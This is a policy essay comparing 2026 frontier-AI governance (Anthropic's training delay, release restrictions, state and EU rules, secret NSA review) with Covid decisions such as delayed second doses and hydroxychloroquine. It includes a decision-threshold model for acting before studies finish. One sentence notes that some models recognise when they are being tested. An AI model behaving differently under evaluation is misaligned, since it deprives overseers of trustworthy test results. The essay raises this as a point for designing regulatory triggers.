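On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's explanation.

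Anthropic had also paused model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic delayed because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no accident or near miss prompted the delay. This is a reasonable ground for a company to hold itself back, but outsiders could not check how far Anthropic's security and alignment fell short. The JCVI had also changed its mind within weeks, but everyone could see the epidemic that prompted the change.

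One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the six-week delay was a cover, since a company that had just finished training one set of models might be busy refining them anyway. Another replied that a false public announcement would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Others thought the delay was genuine but far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thought was a slight underestimate.

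The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research. While the training run is on hold, the company's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the next model starts later but with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, slows every step because it keeps each new model out of the research that would produce its successor. The table shows the group's median estimates, which are highly uncertain, for waiting periods applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

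| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters were estimating when dangerous AI will arrive, which a six-week delay may barely change even if it takes away much of a company's lead over a rival. Postponing dangerous AI was also not Amodei's main purpose. If Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal in January, the delay will have been useful even if it put off dangerous capabilities by only three days.

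The larger disagreement is about whether to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes it can be built safely. Lifland and his colleagues wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to persuade China to negotiate. They thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. The disagreement depends mainly on how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI, and nobody has a measurement that could settle that.

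This is the only one of the three measures with a published end date, although Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could monitor the delay by checking whether any training run started early and whether security had improved by January.

### What the law lets officials do

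Both of Anthropic's own decisions went further than American law required. The table lists the main public rules for frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Main demands on developers | Can an official order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No, only seek fines |
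| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, only seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Document models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce risks | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor | No, the commitments are voluntary |

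The dates and duties under the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those under the Illinois law come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws mostly contain what Casper and colleagues call process rules. They would have produced useful information about all three decisions but would not have let a governor keep Mythos Preview off the market.

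SB 53 can discourage a release indirectly, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that promises not to release a model with a certain dangerous ability can therefore be fined for releasing one. But the company writes the promise and can rewrite it, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a firm valued at more than a trillion dollars. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and letting the attorney general ask a court to stop it.

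The EU has the strongest formal power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These are called "requests" in the Act, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, the Commission could have done little about the decisions of 2026. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, after Anthropic had released Fable 5. They apply to models on the European market, so they would hardly reach one that an American company was still training or using only internally. The Act also leaves national security to member states, and the Commission couldn't recall an open-weight model.

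The White House accord is formally the weakest, because a company that backed out would break no law. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

In practice the American government seems to have more control than any of this suggests. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not say what legal authority it rested on. If the report is right, officials can stop a model, and nobody outside can find out which models they stopped or why.

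VandeHei thought this was smart, proactive governance. It may well have prevented harm, and the agency has technical skills that few others in government can match. But the companies can't easily appeal, and voters can't judge whether the officials stopped too much or too little. The FDA published its refusal to change the vaccine schedule, so others could criticize it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agreed that the government should have this power but thought contested judgements were unavoidable because no one can currently measure AI risk well.

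### Whether AI has a JCVI

Britain could change its vaccine schedule quickly because it already had the JCVI, a committee that was independent of the manufacturers, could see unpublished data and compared both plans across the whole population, and because ministers usually took its advice.

No AI body does all of this. Britain's AI Security Institute comes close on access and skill, since companies let it test models before release. It tells the public what a model can do but not whether a company should release it. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the companies told about their code-breaking findings, also tests models. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* are independent and cover the whole field, but they rely on published research, report about once a year, and deliberately make no policy recommendations.

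On paper, the body most like the JCVI is the EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Its members must be independent of AI developers. They advise the Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then test or restrict the model, so the panel, like the JCVI, has a decision-maker to advise. But its role is narrower. The JCVI had to compare the harm done by two imperfect plans, whereas the panel warns about dangerous models. If its experts are asked only whether a model is dangerous, they have no reason to estimate what people lose by waiting for it.

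The United States has had a standing body for a related problem since well before the AI findings. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian discusses, officials from several agencies decide whether the government should disclose a software flaw it knows about or keep it for spying. They use agreed criteria to weigh the benefits of secrecy against public safety, a comparison like the JCVI's. But all the members are government officials and the NSA runs the secretariat, so no member independently represents the companies and people who rely on the software. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

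A small example shows that quick independent advice is possible. When Anthropic published its papers on 30 November, a panel of cryptographers assessed them almost at once in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the main result did not break the American post-quantum standards, and advised organisations to keep moving to them. It was so quick that its members had probably seen the papers in advance. The panel did for published research roughly what the JCVI did for the vaccine trials. The public got no such assessment of the secret findings, which worried the government more.

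## Rules for acting before the studies are done

An expert panel can assess a danger quickly, as the cryptographers did in November 2026, but officials still have to decide whether to act on its assessment or wait for a better one. They can decide in advance how sure they need to be before acting, and agree on procedures that make a wrong decision easier to correct.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a regulator suspects that a new product is dangerous, and a study will settle the question in T weeks. The regulator can restrict the product now or wait for the study. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss each week if it is, and r the share of that loss that a restriction would prevent. The restriction itself causes a loss of C a week, and undoing it causes a further loss of K if the danger turns out not to be real. All the losses have to be in the same unit, such as lives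 or money.

Acting costs CT whatever the study finds. It saves rLT if the danger is real and costs an extra K if it isn't. On average, acting is better than waiting when

p × rLT > CT + (1 − p) × K

which is the same as

p > (CT + K) ÷ (rLT + K)

In an invented example, the study is 12 weeks away. The restriction would prevent half of a weekly loss of 20, but it causes a loss of 1 a week, and undoing it causes a loss of 6. The threshold is (12 + 6) ÷ (120 + 6), or 14%. If undoing the restriction causes a loss of 60, the threshold rises to 40%. The table shows what happens when other features of the example change.

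| Change to the example | Act if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Undoing a mistake costs 60 instead of 6 | 40% |
| The study reports in 4 weeks instead of 12 | 22% |
| A milder restriction costs 0.3 a week and 2 to undo, and prevents 40% of the loss | 6% |
| Losses double every three weeks | 3% |
| Waiting forfeits the chance to act later, and the harm would last a year | 4% |

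K covers everything that doesn't go back to normal when the restriction ends, such as a cancelled product or lost public trust. If K were zero, the threshold would be C ÷ rL, which is 10% in the example, however long the study took. A study due soon is a reason to wait only if a mistaken restriction would be hard to undo. With K at 60 and four weeks to go, the regulator should wait unless the chance of danger is above 64%.

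Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a developer releases an open-weight AI model (the last row of the table). A regulator who waits for the study can't impose the restriction afterward, so acting now prevents harm after the study as well as during it.

Under this rule, a regulator who always acts at a 14% threshold will impose about six unnecessary restrictions for every useful one, and the public will remember the unnecessary ones. The rule also ignores who bears the burden, so it can't resolve the fairness objection to first-doses-first.

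For AI, the main difficulty is estimating the inputs. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak differed 200-fold, enough to put the answer on either side of almost any threshold. The share of harm prevented, r, may be close to zero if a rival already sells an equally capable model. T may have no clear value, because Active Site's trial took more than a year to prepare and run, and newer models came out before it ended. The arithmetic still helps identify which number people disagree about and whether a cheaper or more reversible measure would make the disagreement matter less.

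### Procedures to prepare in advance

Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, advises governments to agree before an emergency on their aims and on the criteria for tightening measures and declaring the emergency over. AI regulators could do the same, and several proposals already cover part of this.

Access to data should come first, because a regulator who needs a company's results this week is in a poor position to bargain. The JCVI saw AstraZeneca's data under a non-disclosure agreement and couldn't show them to the public. An agreement made before an emergency could also settle what the regulator may publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends more disclosure by companies and a system for reporting harm after release. That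 system would be AI's nearest equivalent to the monitoring that detected the rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Hallett wants to strengthen such monitoring for medicines by giving regulators up-to-date patient data from across the UK.

If-then commitments would supply the triggers, but their effect depends heavily on how companies word them. A company could promise to add safeguards if a trial shows that its model doubles novices' success rate, or to add them unless a trial rules this out. Active Site's trial put the ratio of success rates between 0.24 and 2.62, so it neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out. After such a result, only the second promise would require the company to act. It is best to choose the wording before anyone has seen the results. Bommasani and colleagues add that officials need a way to revise thresholds, and to replace the measure itself if it stops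 tracking the risk. Triggers also need to rest on more than test scores, since some models recognise when they are being tested.

The table's 6% row supports taking small steps early. Hallett found that introducing contact tracing, face coverings and other sustainable measures sooner might have avoided or reduced the need for lockdowns. An AI developer that runs a new model on its own servers could give it to trusted users first and widen access in stages. The METR researcher similarly proposes releasing models on the basis of quick tests and tightening safeguards after periodic large trials. Some harm from a precaution can't be undone, but governments can agree in advance to compensate the people who suffer it. Britain has a payment scheme for people injured by vaccines, but Hallett found that it didn't support them enough.

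Measures should also produce evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to collect, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy". Most of the proposals concern disclosure, but a restriction can also include an experiment. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it could have chosen by lottery among equally suitable applicants and compared how many flaws were fixed by those with and without access. This would have given Epoch AI a better answer to its question about the model's practical advantage. Anthropic would still have had to give makers of essential software access without a lottery.

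On publishing the reasons, Hallett concluded that the public "can and must be trusted with both knowledge and uncertainty". A government that restricts research on code-breaking can't publish the method it is worried about, but it could say publicly that it has restricted the research, under what legal power, and when it will next review the decision.

### Hydroxychloroquine

These procedures need testing on a decision that went badly. On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for people in hospital with Covid-19. Both drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory tests. The evidence from patients was a brief report comparing 100 people in China with an unspecified control group, and a French survey of 20 people with a non-randomised comparison group. According to The BMJ, the FDA went ahead although scientific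 advisers had warned that no randomised trial supported the drugs for these patients. President Trump had said the week before the authorisation that hydroxychloroquine showed "tremendous promise".

As safeguards, the FDA limited the drugs to hospital patients, whom staff could watch for side effects, and only if they couldn't join a trial. The legal standard was low, since the agency needed only a reasonable belief that the drugs "may be effective" and that their benefits outweighed their risks. Doctors had prescribed both drugs safely for decades for other diseases.

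The FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for Covid-19 contributed to a shortage. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that both drugs were on the official shortage list because of increased demand, and people with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis depend on hydroxychloroquine. Many doctors were already prescribing it for Covid-19 before the authorisation, though, so the FDA's decision can explain only part of the shortage.

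The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 11 weeks. By then a randomised trial of 150 hospital patients had found that the virus cleared about as quickly without hydroxychloroquine (a median of 7 days) as with it (8 days). A large randomised trial had found no benefit for survival, time in hospital or the need for a ventilator. Doctors had also reported serious heart problems in patients taking the drug.

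The agency's reviewers also found a flaw in the original argument. The laboratory studies had measured how much drug in the fluid around infected cells was needed to stop the virus, but the authorisation had relied on the much higher concentrations that the drugs reach in lung tissue, where much of the drug is inside cells. The concentration outside the cells, which is the fair comparison, would have been well below the effective level at the authorised doses, and a dose large enough to work would have been toxic. The reviewers reached this view mostly by rereading the publications that the FDA had used in March, so a second team of pharmacologists might have caught the problem before any patient took the drugs.

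### Learning while treating

Britain also tested hydroxychloroquine, in the RECOVERY trial (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy). Doctors in ordinary hospitals enrolled patients, and a computer randomly assigned them to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The investigators announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine had shown no benefit, so RECOVERY was very probably the large trial that the FDA cited ten days later.

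RECOVERY also identified dexamethasone, a common anti-inflammatory drug. Hallett called it arguably the most important treatment of the pandemic and cited an estimate that by March 2021 it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and 1 million worldwide. The research moved quickly because officials had prepared for it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty testified that officials began planning research in late January 2020 and had studies running in March. The four nations recruited patients jointly, which made enrolment faster and more diverse, according to *Chapter 9* of the government's technical report on the pandemic. An NHS witness told the Inquiry that a scheme called RAPID C-19 then got proven drugs to patients, sometimes within days of an evidence review.

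Doctors in RECOVERY gave each drug to some of their patients while they were still testing whether it worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug would prevent 20 deaths among 1,000 hospital patients if it works, and that its side effects would kill one of them whether or not it works. Giving it to all 1,000 saves lives on average if the chance that it works is above 5%. At a chance of 10%, it saves one life on average (10% of 20, minus 1). A trial that gives the drug to half the patients saves half a life on average, but it also shows doctors how to treat everyone who falls ill later. The trial is therefore much the better choice unless the epidemic is nearly over.

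### Whether the rules separate the cases

The act-or-wait rule works for treatments too, if p is the chance that the remedy works. On its own, it would not reliably have stopped the FDA from authorizing hydroxychloroquine. Covid-19 was killing many patients, the drug was cheap and familiar, and a doctor in March 2020 could reasonably have put its chance of working above 5%. The procedures don't clearly separate hydroxychloroquine from Britain's delayed second doses either.

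| | Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020 | Delayed second doses, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the treatment worked | Laboratory tests and reports on 120 patients | For Pfizer's vaccine, a randomised trial of more than 43,000 people |
| Randomised study built in | No | No |
| Fixed end date | No | No, but each person was due a second dose within 12 weeks |
| Reasons published | Yes | Yes, though some data stayed confidential |
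| Reversal or change | Revoked after 11 weeks | Shortened for priority groups after 19 weeks, because of Delta |

The two decisions look similar in procedure, and neither included a randomised study, though one was feasible at the time. The FDA restricted the drugs to patients outside trials, which protected trial recruitment, but doctors could learn little from the patients they treated because they had no proper comparison group. Britain rejected Bird's proposal to randomise some second doses.

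The vaccine and hydroxychloroquine decisions did differ in the evidence for the treatment. The JCVI's advisers could say how effective one dose had to be for the plan to succeed, and among people at equal risk that figure was below the lower limit of their estimate of one dose's effectiveness. The FDA had no estimate of how many deaths hydroxychloroquine would prevent, so it had nothing to compare with the risks. A requirement to state the expected effect, its range and the break-even point would have allowed the vaccine decision and exposed the weakness of the hydroxychloroquine decision.

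Few measures against catastrophic AI risks would meet that requirement, because officials would have forecasts and laboratory exercises, not estimated effects. A strict version would therefore forbid almost any early action on those risks. A more workable version would let officials take mild, reversible steps based on a forecast, but require an estimated effect before they impose anything burdensome or hard to undo. The procedures would matter more for AI than they did for the vaccine, because the first decision is more likely to be wrong. Regular review ended the hydroxychloroquine mistake within three months. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) explains that the agency has a duty to keep reviewing its emergency authorisations.

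### February 2020

The Inquiry mainly criticised Britain's four governments for waiting. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". She accepted that ministers at first lacked data and did not fully understand the epidemic. But they knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would be infected. She thought stricter measures before 16 March might have shortened the first lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

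In her full report, Hallett drew a lesson from this for future emergencies, that not making a decision is itself a decision not to act. Her reasoning was that governments may have to act before they have definitive evidence, to avoid being forced into harsher measures later. This matches the case in the table where losses double every three weeks, which lowers the threshold from 14% to 3%. The argument is weaker where harm grows slowly or not at all. She also thought lockdowns should be a last resort, so she was not endorsing every early measure regardless of the harm it does.

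Hallett cited an estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure has the same weakness as the estimates for delayed doses. It comes from a model of something that didn't happen, and people might have behaved differently under an earlier order. The head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented its modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*. The case for acting sooner doesn't depend on the exact number.

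While ministers hesitated, research funders acted on the same uncertain information and invited scientists to apply for money for Covid-19 studies. Preparing a trial is cheap and easy to abandon, so it takes very little evidence to justify. A government unsure whether an AI danger is real could likewise pay for tests, hire staff and draft an order without issuing it.

### Hindsight and the choice of examples

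Hallett judged February 2020 with hindsight. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, government scientists at the time underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak, so ministers who waited were partly following advice. Hallett's criticism is fairest where it rests on what ministers had already been told, including the worst case.

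An inquiry into a catastrophe also leaves out the warnings that turned out to be false alarms. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond an army base, and stopped after reports of a rare paralysing illness among the vaccinated. Estimating how often signs like those of February 2020 lead to disaster requires counting the false alarms too. This matters especially for AI because people disagree about whether the danger exists, whereas everyone could see that Covid was real when they were deciding about vaccines and hydroxychloroquine.

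First-doses-first is an attractive example partly because it turned out well. If protection from one dose of Pfizer's vaccine had collapsed in week 8, people would now cite the JCVI's decision as a warning against improvising with medicines, though the evidence behind it would have been the same. Delta also arrived at a time that increased the benefit. A fairer test is whether the reasoning was sound when the decision was made. By that test, the JCVI was right in December 2020 to delay most second doses by some weeks but had weaker grounds for making the oldest people wait 12, while the FDA's error over hydroxychloroquine was partly visible in March 2020. Officials can make their decisions easier to judge later by writing down, before they act, what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is.

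### Measures that outlast the emergency

Critics of early action fear that temporary powers will become permanent. In 2001 the American Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Britain lifted its last Covid-19 restrictions only in May 2022. Ministers had imposed them under ordinary public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, whose emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Hallett found that using public health law allowed rapid action but reduced parliamentary scrutiny, and she recommended more scrutiny of emergency powers.

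The danger is greater with AI, because an official can promise to lift a measure once the studies are done even if no study is under way. Bommasani and colleagues' principles provide for revising thresholds, but not for ending a restriction automatically. Anthropic's training delay had a published end date, while the reported pause in code-breaking research has none. A regulator could set an end date at the start, fund a study due to finish before then, and let a separate body decide on any renewal.

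End dates also carry a risk. If a restriction on an open-weight model lapses because a committee failed to meet, the model could be released, and nobody could take it back. For releases that can't be undone, the law could extend the restriction for a few weeks while the committee decides, and require the committee to publish its vote. The Patriot Act suggests that an end date alone is weak protection, since legislators needed only a majority to renew its powers. A requirement for new evidence at each renewal would be harder to get around, but only if someone had been collecting that evidence.
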